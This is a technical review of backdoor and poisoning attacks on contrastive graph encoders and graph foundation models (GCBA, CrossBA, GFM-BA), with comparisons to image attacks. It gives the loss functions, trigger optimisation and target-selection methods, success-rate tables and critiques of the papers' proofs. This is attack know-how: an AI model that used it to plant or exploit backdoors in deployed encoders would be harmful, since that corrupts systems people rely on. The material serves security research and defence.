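The perfect score for GCA on DBLP doesn't show that the trigger's features matter, because a randomly chosen existing node also scored 100% there on both measures. The features mattered much more elsewhere. On Cora with GRACE, an existing node succeeded 27.4% of the time, a trigger with random feature flips 90.3%, and the tuned trigger 96.2%. Most of the gain came from using an unusual trigger rather than from tuning it, perhaps because an existing paper's words also appear in many clean papers from other classes.

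Tuning the trigger mattered more against CCA-SSG on Cora, where random flips had a success rate of only 44.9% and the tuned trigger 73.3%. Removing the limit on how many features the attacker could change raised the rate to 97.7%. On this dataset, CCA-SSG therefore seems to resist weak triggers better than GRACE does, but not strong ones.

The results for GAT encoders are less reliable. With GRACE on Cora, the success rate was 89.2%, a little below the GCN result. On DBLP it was 95.1%, but the flipping rate was only 50%. All the GCA figures for GAT match those for GCN, which looks like a copying error.

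### When the victim uses another method

The attacker must choose a contrastive method for the surrogate encoder without knowing which one the victim will use. To measure how much a wrong guess weakens the attack, Zhang and colleagues used a transfer ratio, the success rate on the victim's method divided by the success rate on the attacker's. On Cora, the ratio ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 across the six mismatched pairs of methods. Over all five datasets, most pairs had ratios above 0.8.

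A high ratio does not always mean a high success rate. If the denominators are the rates in the table above, a trigger designed with CCA-SSG and used against GRACE has a ratio of 0.95 but succeeds only about 70% of the time. A trigger designed with GRACE and used against CCA-SSG has a ratio of 1.00 and would succeed about 96% of the time, well above the 73.3% for a trigger designed with CCA-SSG itself. So the weak result on Cora is probably due in part to CCA-SSG being a poor surrogate for designing triggers. An attacker who doesn't know which method the victim will use might do better to design with GRACE.

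### How images differ

In image encoders, by comparison, random cropping can separate a trigger from the object next to it. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses this in an attack called CorruptEncoder, which pastes an object from the target class and a small trigger patch onto an unrelated background. If one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger, the contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of the two crops together.

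They calculated which layout makes such a split most likely. The object should sit in a corner of a background about twice its width or height, and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. With three reference images and 0.5% of the pretraining data poisoned, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The same experiment with different augmentations gave very different results:

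| Augmentations during pretraining | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard set | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Random cropping only | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Standard set without random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Localised cropping | 56.3% | 0.9% |

Localised cropping takes the second crop from close to the first, so both views tend to contain the object, the trigger or neither. It stops the attack but lowers accuracy by about five points. The graph equivalent would be to drop the same edges from both views, so that the trigger would never appear in only one view. The graph ablation doesn't suggest that this would help, because the attack was strongest when both views always contained the trigger.

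CTRL, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside their blending model, takes the opposite approach to CorruptEncoder by using a trigger that survives cropping. The trigger is a faint change to certain frequencies across the whole image. CTRL adds it only to images of the target class, as SSL-Backdoor does with its patch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CTRL succeeded 61.9% to 85.3% of the time, depending on the contrastive method, compared with 33.2% to 53.1% for SSL-Backdoor. When Li and colleagues fixed SSL-Backdoor's patch in a corner, where crops often miss it, its success rate fell to about 11%, close to chance for ten classes.

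These results suggest a different explanation for SSL-Backdoor's weakness than the one Zhang and colleagues gave in their graph paper. Co-occurrence can work well if the trigger reliably survives augmentation. A trigger edge in a graph needs no special design to survive, since at GRACE's drop rates it appears in at least one view 92% of the time.

As Li and colleagues strengthened CTRL's trigger in both the poisoned data and the test inputs, the success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero. They explain that an overly strong trigger dominates the embedding, so triggered images no longer resemble the target class. This drop did not appear in the graph experiments, where larger feature budgets generally raised the success rate.

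### Later work on poisoned graphs

Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed another poisoning attack, GRBA, in *Backdoor attacks on unsupervised graph representation learning*. It uses gradients to choose changes to the features and edges of a small part of an unlabelled graph. It targets encoders that learn by maximising mutual information, including contrastive ones. Because GRBA acts directly on the embeddings, the attacker does not need to know the downstream task. Feng and colleagues report that it is effective and hard to detect in node-level and graph-level tasks, and apply it to clustering as well as classification.

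In 2025, *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* tested poisoned graphs on victims that used GRACE and CCA-SSG. Its attack, CP-GBA, succeeded about 91% to 93% of the time without a defence, including on OGB-arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 nodes. But the attacker also gives the poisoned nodes the target label, and the victim trains the classifier on the same graph. The backdoor could therefore enter through the classifier's labels as well as the encoder, so the result isn't a larger-scale replication of GCBA-poisoning, which the study did not re-test.

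An attack's success rate can be misleading without the model's clean accuracy. In the same experiments, two older attacks, SBA and GTA, had a 100% success rate against contrastive victims on PubMed, but clean accuracy was only 20%, compared with about 84% for a clean model. A model that inaccurate would be useless to the victim, and the attack would be obvious.

Augmentations may also make it harder for the attacker to design a good trigger. In *Unsupervised graph poisoning via augmentation-free cluster contrast*, a study of untargeted poisoning, Peng and Xu argue that random augmentations give the attacker biased and noisy gradients, so they work on the original graph instead. GCBA-poisoning tunes its trigger through the same kind of random views and may have the same problem, but nobody seems to have tested a version without random views.

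Work on images has moved faster. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) studies an attacker much like the one in GCBA-poisoning, who has a few examples of the target class and does not know the victim's contrastive method. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) cites several recent attacks on image encoders, including some with triggers designed around the augmentations. By contrast, the section on graph attacks in the January 2026 survey by Kuniyilh and Machacy is only one sentence long.

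## Attacking an encoder before its task is known

GCBA-crafting needs examples of the target class, and aiming at a cluster centre instead often fails or ruins the encoder's accuracy. Lyu and colleagues designed CrossBA in 2024 for an attacker who has no such examples. This attacker controls all of pretraining but cannot access the user's data or prompt training.

### The trigger as its own target

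The trigger is a triangle of three connected nodes. To attack an input graph, the attacker adds one edge between a trigger node and a randomly chosen anchor node in the input graph. The same attack works for classifying whole graphs and single nodes, because in node classification the input graph is the node together with its surroundings.

CrossBA has no class to target, so it uses the trigger's own embedding as the target. The attacker passes the trigger alone, a three-node graph, through the encoder, then trains the encoder to give nearly the same embedding to any graph with the trigger attached.

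This target is easier to reach than an arbitrary point because every triggered graph already contains the trigger. Suppose the readout sums the node embeddings and the connecting edge has no effect on them. If the clean graph's embedding is (10, 0) and the trigger's is (0, 3), the triggered graph's is (10, 3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 to the trigger's. If the encoder learns to make the trigger nodes' embeddings ten times as large, the sum becomes (10, 30) and the similarity rises to 0.95.

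Using the trigger's embedding also removes the risk, seen in BadEncoder's truck tests, that the classifier mislabels the target embedding. In CrossBA, the target class is whichever class the user's classifier assigns to the trigger's embedding, so the attacker no longer chooses it.

### Four losses and two alternating steps

Let $f$ be a clean encoder, $f'$ the backdoored one, $G$ a pretraining graph, $\Delta$ the trigger and $G \oplus \Delta$ the graph with the trigger attached. The attacker minimises

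$$L_{\text{bkd}} + L_{\text{con}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{feat}}$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ is the GraphCL contrastive loss on clean graphs and the other three are

$$L_{\text{bkd}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_G\,\text{sim}\big(f'(G\oplus\Delta), f'(\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_G\,\text{sim}\big(f'(G\oplus\Delta), f'(G)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_G\,\text{sim}\big(f'(G), f(G)\big)$$

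$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_G \sum_{v\in\Delta}\text{sim}(x_v, x_a)$$

Here $x_v$ and $x_a$ are the features of a trigger node and of the anchor. The first half of $L_{\text{bkd}}$ pulls the embeddings of triggered graphs towards the trigger's embedding, and the second half pushes each away from the embedding of its clean version. $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the embeddings of clean graphs close to those from the clean encoder, much like the second loss in GCBA-crafting. $L_{\text{feat}}$ makes the trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to, so a user who looks for edges between dissimilar nodes is less likely to find the trigger. Lyu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 on most datasets.

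The attacker first trains a clean encoder with the contrastive loss and makes a copy to corrupt. Each round of the attack then has two steps:

1. With the encoder frozen, the attacker adjusts the trigger's features to reduce $L_{\text{bkd}} + \beta L_{\text{feat}}$.
2. With the trigger frozen, the attacker adjusts the encoder's weights to pull triggered graphs towards the trigger's embedding and keep clean graphs near their original embeddings.

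The target embedding changes in both steps because it depends on the trigger and the encoder. Lyu and colleagues note that optimising it as a free vector instead might push it to an extreme value that no real graph produces, which would be easier to detect.

The second step, as written, omits both $L_{\text{con}}$ and the $\lambda$ term. If the formula is complete, contrastive learning shapes only the clean encoder, and only $L_{\text{align}}$ preserves the user's accuracy after that.

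### Five kinds of shift

Pretraining data can differ from the user's data in many ways. Lyu and colleagues tested five:

- **Task:** the attacker pretrains on ENZYMES, a collection of 600 enzyme graphs used for classifying whole graphs, and the user classifies papers in CiteSeer.
- **Domain:** the attacker pretrains on products in Amazon Photo, and the user classifies papers in Cora.
- **Dataset:** both graphs come from the same domain, such as Cora for pretraining and CiteSeer for the task.
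- **Class:** both parts come from Cora, but the user's classes do not appear in the pretraining part.
- **Distribution:** both parts come from Cora and have the same classes, but the data follow different distributions.

The user adapts the encoder with one of three prompt methods: All-in-One, which Sun, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *All in One* (2023); ProG-Meta, which adds meta-learning to All-in-One; or the method from *GraphPrompt* (2023). The encoder is either a GAT or a graph transformer, which combines message passing with the self-attention used in language models. The five datasets are CiteSeer, Cora, the two Amazon graphs and ENZYMES. The encoders for All-in-One and ProG-Meta learn by contrastive pretraining, but those for GraphPrompt learn to predict links, so the GraphPrompt results are less direct evidence about contrastive encoders.

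These datasets have different numbers of features, so Lyu and colleagues make the experiments possible by compressing every node's features to 100 numbers with singular value decomposition. The attacker's trigger presumably consists of compressed features too. A real attacker would have the harder task of writing a paper or listing a product whose raw features compress to the right values, because the user performs that compression on data the attacker has never seen.

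### Success rates

The tests cover 132 combinations of shift, dataset, prompt method and encoder. CrossBA's ASR was at least 87% in all of them and rounded to 100% in 113. Clean accuracy never fell by more than six percentage points. The table compares CrossBA with the version of GCBA that targets a randomly chosen cluster centre, using a GAT encoder to classify CiteSeer nodes.

| Shift | Prompt | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, CrossBA | ASR, CrossBA | Accuracy, GCBA | ASR, GCBA |
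|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distribution | All-in-One | 84% | 83% | 90% | 24% | 51% |
| Class | All-in-One | 93% | 93% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Dataset | All-in-One | 81% | 83% | 100% | 24% | 48% |
| Domain | All-in-One | 74% | 76% | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Task | All-in-One | 76% | 75% | 100% | 50% | 23% |
| Distribution | GraphPrompt | 76% | 80% | 100% | 69% | 5% |
| Class | GraphPrompt | 88% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 5% |
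| Dataset | GraphPrompt | 72% | 67% | 97% | 72% | 9% |
| Domain | GraphPrompt | 72% | 76% | 100% | 75% | 85% |
| Task | GraphPrompt | 74% | 75% | 100% | 70% | 3% |

The missing flipping rates matter little here. If every triggered input goes to the target class, the flipping rate is also 100%, provided that some inputs were in other classes before the trigger was added, and the high clean accuracy shows that they were. That reasoning doesn't apply to GCBA's 100% in the domain row, where accuracy was only 24%, because a classifier that put nearly every input in one class could produce both numbers.

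The distinction matters more for the weaker CrossBA results. One of the two 87% rates comes from ProG-Meta on Cora. Many of ProG-Meta's accuracies are exactly 50%, which suggests that its tasks have two classes. If half the inputs were already in the target class, an 87% ASR would mean a flipping rate of 74%.

CrossBA and GCBA differ in more than the target embedding in this comparison. Lyu and colleagues trained the backdoored encoder with a learning rate of 0.001 for GCBA, following the original attack, and 0.0001 for CrossBA. The higher rate could account for some of GCBA's loss of accuracy. CrossBA is clearly the better attack in these tests, but the tests don't show how much of its advantage comes from using the trigger as its own target.

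The accuracy figures also seem noisy. With ProG-Meta and a GAT pretrained on ENZYMES, accuracy on CiteSeer was 64% for the clean encoder and 90% for the backdoored one. A backdoor is unlikely to improve accuracy by 26 points, so the difference probably comes from variation in pretraining or adaptation. Changes of a few points are therefore hard to interpret.

### The ablation

Lyu and colleagues also ran CrossBA with trigger optimisation, $L_{\text{align}}$ and $L_{\text{feat}}$ removed one at a time. In the cross-task test with GraphPrompt, the full attack succeeded 90% of the time, and removing any of them reduced the rate to below 20%.

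However, they ran these tests only with a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes. Without $L_{\text{feat}}$, the trigger may have failed because the defence cut it off, so the test doesn't measure how much the loss contributes without a defence. The version without trigger optimisation fixes both the trigger and the target embedding, so their separate effects are unknown. The drop without $L_{\text{align}}$ resembles the BadEncoder ablation, where removing the loss that protects ordinary images also ruined the attack.

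The size of the trigger had less effect. On CiteSeer, the success rate stayed above 80% for every number of trigger nodes tested.

### Do prompts help the backdoor transfer?

Lyu and colleagues argue that graph prompts make the problem worse. In their account, a prompt improves accuracy by bringing the user's graphs closer to the graphs the frozen encoder was pretrained on. Because the user adds the same prompt to every input, it also brings triggered inputs closer to the triggered graphs on which the attacker trained the encoder, so the backdoor transfers more easily.

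The formal version starts from a theorem that Long, Cao and colleagues proved in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015). It concerns a classifier that moves from old data to new data. The error on the new data is at most the error on the old data, plus twice a distance $d$ between the two distributions, plus a constant. The distance compares similarities within each dataset to similarities across them:

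$$d^2 = \bar{s}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{s}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{old,new}}$$

where each $\bar{s}$ is an average similarity between pairs of examples. By treating the backdoor loss as a classification error and applying the theorem more than once, Lyu and colleagues obtain a bound on the backdoor loss in the user's task:

$$L_{\text{bkd}}^{\text{user}} \leq L_{\text{con}}^{\text{pre}} + 2\sqrt{2B - S_1} + 2\sqrt{2B - S_2} + C, \qquad B = \sqrt{k}\,(k-1)L\mu$$

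where

- $L_{\text{con}}^{\text{pre}}$ is the contrastive loss during pretraining;
- $S_1$ is the average similarity between altered copies of the trigger and triggered pretraining graphs;
- $S_2$ is the average similarity between triggered pretraining graphs and the user's triggered graphs with the prompt added;
- $k$ is the number of nodes in a graph, and $\mu$ limits the overall size of its feature matrix;
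- $L$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change when its input changes;
- $C$ is a constant.

The prompt affects only $S_2$. A higher similarity lowers the bound, as the argument requires, but by very little. For graphs with 20 nodes, feature vectors of length 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, $\mu = \sqrt{20}$ and $B = 380$. The term with $S_2$ is then 55.14 if the similarity is 0 and 55.10 if it is 1. The backdoor loss can't exceed 1.05, assuming cosine similarity and $\lambda = 0.05$. Even with two-node graphs, each square-root term would be at least 3.4, which is still above that maximum.

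The bound is so loose that it would hold whether or not the backdoor worked. It suggests that more similarity should help the attacker, but it guarantees nothing about a particular prompt or encoder.

### Checking the proof

Most of the looseness comes from one step in the appendix, which replaces the similarities within each dataset with the upper limit $B$. The step assumes that, for any similarity function, the similarity of two embeddings is never greater than the length of one of them. This is false for the RBF kernel, $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, which the appendix uses elsewhere, because two identical embeddings of length 0.5 have a similarity of 1.

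The proof could have used a simpler limit of 1, since the RBF kernel never exceeds that value. It also omits the factor of 2 on the last term of $d^2$. With both changes, the prompt term becomes $2\sqrt{2 - 2S_2}$, which falls from 2.0 to about 0.9 as the similarity $S_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The prompt would then visibly affect the bound, but the bound still wouldn't guarantee a successful attack, because the other terms remain and $C$ is unknown. $C$ includes the lowest loss that a single encoder could achieve on both the clean and backdoor tasks, so it may be large if the two conflict.

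The contrastive loss in the bound also differs from the one that pretraining minimises. In the appendix's derivation for the backdoor, it measures how well the encoder matches the trigger to altered copies of itself. Good performance on ordinary graphs doesn't ensure that this loss is small.

In a separate proof of the claim about prompts, Lyu and colleagues show that, for clean graphs, some prompt maximises the similarity between the pretraining graphs and the user's graphs. $S_2$ concerns triggered graphs, but the difference matters little under the proof's assumption of a linear encoder that adds up node embeddings. The trigger then adds almost the same vector to every graph, so a prompt that brings the clean graphs together also brings the triggered ones together. A GAT or graph transformer isn't linear, so the trigger's effect can depend on the prompt and the rest of the graph.

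The best prompt in the proof may not be very good, either. With a linear encoder, the prompt adds the same vector to all the user's graphs, so at best it can move their average embedding onto the average of the pretraining graphs, but it can't correct the differences between individual graphs.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks* that a vector added to every node's features can imitate any other prompt. Wang, Sun and Cheng (2024) point out in *Does Graph Prompt Work?* that this result requires an encoder without nonlinear layers. They extend it to nonlinear encoders whose weight matrices have full row rank, but only for one graph at a time. If one prompt has to serve many graphs, a prompt with a single node or vector leaves an error that tuning cannot remove. Adding prompt nodes reduces the error, which was fairly small with about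 ten nodes in their tests on synthetic graphs. The All-in-One prompts in the CrossBA experiments have 15 nodes, so they may be flexible enough.

A prompt's flexibility doesn't determine how users will tune it. Fang and colleagues describe prompt tuning as a search for the prompt and task header that best predict the user's labels, and Wang and colleagues define it similarly. Neither objective rewards similarity to the pretraining graphs. Tuning might increase that similarity as a side effect, or reduce it if the classes are easier to separate farther from the pretraining graphs' embeddings.

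For GraphPrompt, a much simpler argument explains why the backdoor survives. The prompt vector $p$ multiplies embeddings that the encoder has already computed. If the readout is a sum or an average, a triggered graph with embedding $x$ ends up at $p \odot x$ and the target embedding $z$ at $p \odot z$, and

$$\lVert p\odot x - p\odot z\rVert \leq \max_i |p_i|\;\lVert x-z\rVert$$

Two embeddings that start close together therefore stay close unless the prompt has large entries. This explains why the prompt doesn't remove the backdoor, but not why the prompt would strengthen it. It also assumes the encoder already places the user's triggered graphs near the target.

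The most direct test would be to adapt the same backdoored encoder with and without a prompt and compare the success rates, but the CrossBA experiments don't include this. Lyu and colleagues did vary the number of prompt nodes on CiteSeer and found little effect, but success rates were already above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

### The attacker does not choose the class

All these success rates are for whichever class the target embedding falls in, not one the attacker chose. In a payment network, for example, an attacker might want the trigger to make risky accounts look safe, but it could do the reverse. If the attacker only wants to cause errors, either result may be enough.

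As with the adapted GCBA attack, CrossBA's success rate is divided by the number of classes when the attacker has to name the target class. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* re-tested the attack in 2025 against the GCOPE system on Cora, and CrossBA's rate fell from 100% to 14.3%. The paper tries to solve the problem by preparing several target embeddings.

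With CrossBA, the attacker can find out which class the trigger produces by attaching it to an input and observing the label. But if it isn't the class the attacker wanted, they have no second trigger to try and can't retrain an encoder that the user has already downloaded. The trigger may also produce different classes for two users of the same encoder, because each trains their own classifier.

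## Triggers that work on an unaltered encoder

An attacker may not need to change the encoder. They can download the provider's file and search for a trigger that already sends nodes to the target class. Such a trigger is called a natural backdoor because it arises from ordinary training on clean data. If the provider publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file, users can detect tampering with the weights, but not this attack, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

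The term "backdoor" usually refers to something planted in a model so that one trigger works on many inputs, while the model behaves normally without the trigger. A natural backdoor works the same way, except that nobody planted it. Whether it still counts as a backdoor is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how the attacks work.

### Why the same trigger suits every node

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, looked for a single-node trigger on a trained GCN classifier whose weights they could read but not modify. Their method, LGCB, simplifies the problem by ignoring the ReLU functions. Let $x$ be the trigger's binary features and $w_c$ the combined weights of all layers for class $c$. A trigger attached to node $v$ then contributes $s_v\,x\cdot w_c$ to the node's score for class $c$, where $s_v$ is a positive number that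 depends on the graph. Added up over all rival classes, its contribution to the target class's lead is

$$s_v\, x\cdot a_t, \qquad a_t = \sum_{c}(w_t - w_c)$$

If the attacker can switch on $q$ features, the best ones by this measure are those with the $q$ largest entries in $a_t$. The factor $s_v$ changes the size of the effect but not the ranking of the features, so the same trigger is best for every node, and the attacker doesn't need to see the graph. Chen and colleagues report success rates of almost 100% on two social networks and two citation networks.

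Even the best trigger can fail on a node if $s_v$ is too small. In a two-layer GCN, $s_v$ is about 0.19 for a node with four neighbours and 0.06 for a node with forty. The attacker can compensate by giving the trigger many more active features than an ordinary node has, unless the encoder rescales each node's features first.

### GCBA-natural

LGCB needs a classifier, but a contrastive encoder produces only embeddings. GCBA-natural, the third attack that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2023, therefore uses the embeddings of known target-class nodes as its target. The attacker has the same data as in GCBA-crafting and minimises the same loss $L_{\text{bkd}}$, but tunes only the trigger's features. The second loss, $L_{\text{clr}}$, is unnecessary because the encoder is fixed, so the embeddings of clean nodes can't change.

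Since the encoder can't learn to react to the trigger, the attacker needs a more conspicuous one. The default feature budget is 15%, or about 215 words on Cora, compared with 14 for GCBA-crafting. The success rates were as follows, with flipping rates in brackets:

| Dataset | GRACE | GCA | CCA-SSG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 98.5% (98.3%) | 98.7% (98.5%) | 94.5% (94.0%) |
| CiteSeer | 97.2% (97.1%) | 81.6% (80.8%) | 82.0% (81.3%) |
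| DBLP | 98.6% (92.3%) | 100% (100%) | 99.5% (96.2%) |
| BlogCatalog | 86.5% (82.6%) | 64.5% (57.8%) | 78.2% (72.0%) |
| Flickr | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99.0% (98.6%) |

On Cora with GRACE, this result is slightly better than the 96.3% for GCBA-crafting, which also lowered the user's accuracy by 8.8 points. An attacker who can use a 215-word trigger would gain little in that setting by altering the encoder. Altering it helps more on BlogCatalog with GCA, where GCBA-crafting reached 88.9%.

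Zhang and colleagues also adapted LGCB to contrastive encoders by clustering the embeddings and treating the clusters as classes. With GRACE, it reached 85.3% on Cora but only 17.4% on CiteSeer. It slightly outperformed GCBA-natural on DBLP and matched it on Flickr. It may be weaker elsewhere because the clusters need not match the real classes.

The attack also worked on GAT encoders pretrained with GRACE, with success rates of 99.8% to 100% on four datasets and 72.8% on Flickr. The GAT figures for GCA and CCA-SSG again match those for GCN, probably because of the same copying error as in the poisoning results.

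### Nodes with many neighbours

Since genuine neighbours dilute the trigger, well-connected nodes should be harder to move. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BlogCatalog by counting successes according to the number of neighbours the victim node had:

| Feature budget | 20–29 neighbours | 30–39 neighbours | 40 or more | All nodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 130 of 143 | 92% |
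| 8% | 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 118 of 143 | 83% |
| 4% | 1 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 81 of 143 | 57% |

At the default budget, every failure was on a node with at least 40 neighbours. But the test contained no nodes with fewer than 20 neighbours and only 12 with fewer than 40, so it can't show how much the number of neighbours matters. One added node could still often outweigh 40 genuine neighbours in this test. The feature budget had a much clearer effect.

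The overall rate of 92% doesn't match any of the BlogCatalog results in the main table, so this test probably used a different run or different victim nodes.

### Transfer to other encoders

Across all five datasets, GCBA-natural transferred less well between contrastive methods than the other two GCBA attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being fitted to one unmodified encoder. In the other two attacks, the attacker poisons the data or retrains the encoder, so the victim's model learns something about the trigger. GCBA-natural leaves the encoder unchanged, and a trigger that exploits a quirk of one encoder may have no effect on another.

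Cora is an exception. The attack there kept 94% to 100% of its original success rate on the new encoder, compared with 80% to 92% for GCBA-crafting. The Cora trigger may rely on words typical of the target class, which any good encoder would learn to recognise. Weak transfer matters only if the victim's encoder is private and the attacker can't download it.

### Backdoor or universal perturbation?

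A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a trained model err on many inputs. *CUBA* (2025), a study of backdoors in neural networks, distinguishes these perturbations from backdoors by whether the attacker manipulates training. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) makes the same distinction and classes reusable trigger phrases for unmodified language models as universal perturbations "rather than backdoor attacks". GCBA-natural is not a backdoor by this criterion.

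Graph researchers had already given different names to very similar attacks. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (2020) optimised the features of fake nodes and reached an average success rate of 83% with six fake nodes and three attack nodes. Chen and colleagues also optimised a fake node's features on an unmodified GCN, but called the result a backdoor.

The best case for calling these triggers backdoors comes from Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit whether or not anyone created them on purpose. Their definition has four conditions:

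- the model is accurate on clean inputs;
- the trigger makes it predict the target class;
- the same transformation works on most of the intended inputs;
- people would still classify the altered input as before.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary image and language models. One image classifier assigned 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single class when a patch covered 0.9% of each image. They trace most natural backdoors to the composition of the training data.

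They also distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations, which they describe as small input changes with no particular target class. But the 2020 graph attack did have a target, so this distinction does not separate it from GCBA-natural.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) takes a middle position, calling a universal patch a "ghost" backdoor. It differs from a planted backdoor in two ways, as the attacker can choose a planted trigger freely and a planted trigger usually succeeds more often. The GCBA results support the first difference, since a natural trigger has to fit the encoder. In the poisoning ablation, the trigger had a flipping rate of zero when the encoder had not seen it in training, even though the poisoning attack's default budget is twice that of GCBA-natural. The second difference does not hold on Cora with GRACE, where GCBA-natural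 succeeded at least as often as the planted attacks.

"Universal adversarial perturbation" seems a more accurate name than "backdoor" for a trigger that works on an unaltered encoder, mainly because "backdoor" suggests the wrong remedy. A user can replace a tampered encoder with the original, but these triggers work on the original. A checksum would only confirm that the user has the encoder the attacker designed the trigger for.

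### GFM-BA and graph foundation models

GCBA-natural still needs examples of the target class. GFM-BA (Luo, Sun and colleagues, *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, November 2025) instead uses a large set of candidate target embeddings. It targets graph foundation models, which are pretrained on graphs from several domains. Users can then adapt them to a new domain, sometimes with prompts while keeping the encoder frozen. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) points out that freezing the encoder makes it harder to plant a backdoor during adaptation, but an attack that works on an unaltered encoder avoids this difficulty.

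**Choosing candidates.** The attacker computes embeddings for the nodes in the pretraining graphs and selects 500 of them by farthest point sampling. Starting from any embedding, each step adds the one that is farthest from its nearest selected neighbour:

$$e_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{e}\; \min_{p \in S}\lVert e-p\rVert$$

Here $S$ is the set selected so far. For example, if the embeddings were 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 and the first choice was 0, the next two would be 10 and then 6. Random sampling would pick more often from 0, 1 and 2, which are close together. Spreading the candidates out should make it more likely that at least one falls in each of the user's classes.

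Luo and colleagues offer a proof that the sampling covers more classes as the class centres move apart. The proof has a gap because it assumes that a step that finds a new class at one separation will also find one at a larger separation, even though the earlier steps may have selected different points. The same inequalities support a weaker result. If every embedding lies within distance $\rho$ of its class centre, and the centres are more than $4\rho$ apart, then members of the same class are at most $2\rho$ apart and members of different classes are more than $2\rho$ apart. Each step must then find a new class until none is left. Real classes are rarely so well separated, and the user's classes may differ from those in the pretraining graphs, which may be why the attack uses hundreds of candidates.

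**Fitting a trigger to each node.** The trigger is a triangle of three nodes with identical features. A small neural network, the generator, takes the victim node's features $x_i$ and a candidate embedding $e_j$ and produces the trigger's features:

$$x_{ij}^{\text{tri}} = \text{MLP}\big([x_i \,\|\, e_j]\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the two vectors end to end. The generator is trained to bring the triggered embedding close to $e_j$ and to make the trigger's features resemble the victim's. An extra loss is meant to keep the trigger working if the user later fine-tunes the encoder. Training took 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card. As with CrossBA, a real attacker would still have to create a paper or product listing with the right features.

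The attacker doesn't know which class the user's classifier will assign to each candidate, so they attach a trigger for one candidate, observe the predicted label, and try another candidate if the label isn't the one they want. Luo and colleagues suggest that public rankings or recommendations could provide this feedback.

The paper mentions "a few trial queries" but doesn't give the number. If a seventh of the 500 candidates lead to the target class, an attacker trying them in random order needs about seven attempts on average to find one that works. If only five do, the attacker needs about 84. At three fake nodes per attempt, 84 attempts would add about 250 nodes to the network, unless the attacker can delete or reuse them.

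### A compromised model with unchanged weights

The threat model for GFM-BA doesn't match its method. In the threat model, an attacker controls pretraining, injects a backdoor into the encoder and releases the compromised model. But the method keeps the encoder frozen, so the released encoder would be identical to a clean one. Luo and colleagues say the method uses backdoor logic already present in the encoder.

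The attacker doesn't have to be the model's provider, because anyone who has the encoder and its pretraining graphs could train the generator. But the attacker needs feedback from the user's system, which CrossBA doesn't require.

Luo and colleagues argue that CrossBA amounts to an adversarial evasion attack when the attacker can't choose the class. But if a backdoor attack is defined by whether the attacker alters the model, CrossBA is a backdoor attack and GFM-BA is an evasion attack.

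GFM-BA also has no single reusable trigger, since each node gets its own. Tao and colleagues' definition allows this if a fixed function produces the triggers. But a program that searches for a new adversarial example for every input is also a fixed function, so the definition may be too broad to separate backdoors from adversarial examples. In GFM-BA, the attacker reuses the generator, which can produce a trigger for a new node without another search.

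### Results with and without a chosen class

The tests use three graph foundation models. GCOPE joins its pretraining graphs with virtual nodes, MDGPT adapts to a new domain with two kinds of prompt, and SAMGPT adds learned tokens that represent graph structure. For each test, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model on four datasets and adapted it to the fifth with five labelled examples per class. In the table, "any class" means that the model only has to assign triggered nodes to the same class, and "chosen" means that the attacker chooses the class.

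| Model | Dataset | CrossBA, any class | GFM-BA, any class | CrossBA, chosen | GFM-BA, chosen |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCOPE | Cora | 100% | 100% | 14.29% | 90.40% |
| GCOPE | CiteSeer | 100% | 100% | 16.67% | 89.06% |
| GCOPE | PubMed | 100% | 100% | 33.33% | 100% |
| GCOPE | Photo | 74.00% | 93.20% | 9.25% | 84.53% |
| GCOPE | Computers | 79.80% | 94.40% | 7.98% | 78.54% |
| MDGPT | Cora | 95.14% | 100% | 13.59% | 96.61% |
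| MDGPT | CiteSeer | 92.36% | 100% | 15.39% | 99.43% |
| MDGPT | PubMed | 100% | 100% | 33.33% | 100% |
| MDGPT | Photo | 82.60% | 98.40% | 10.32% | 97.68% |
| MDGPT | Computers | 82.00% | 99.20% | 8.20% | 93.19% |
| SAMGPT | Cora | 95.24% | 100% | 13.61% | 100% |
| SAMGPT | CiteSeer | 100% | 100% | 16.67% | 100% |
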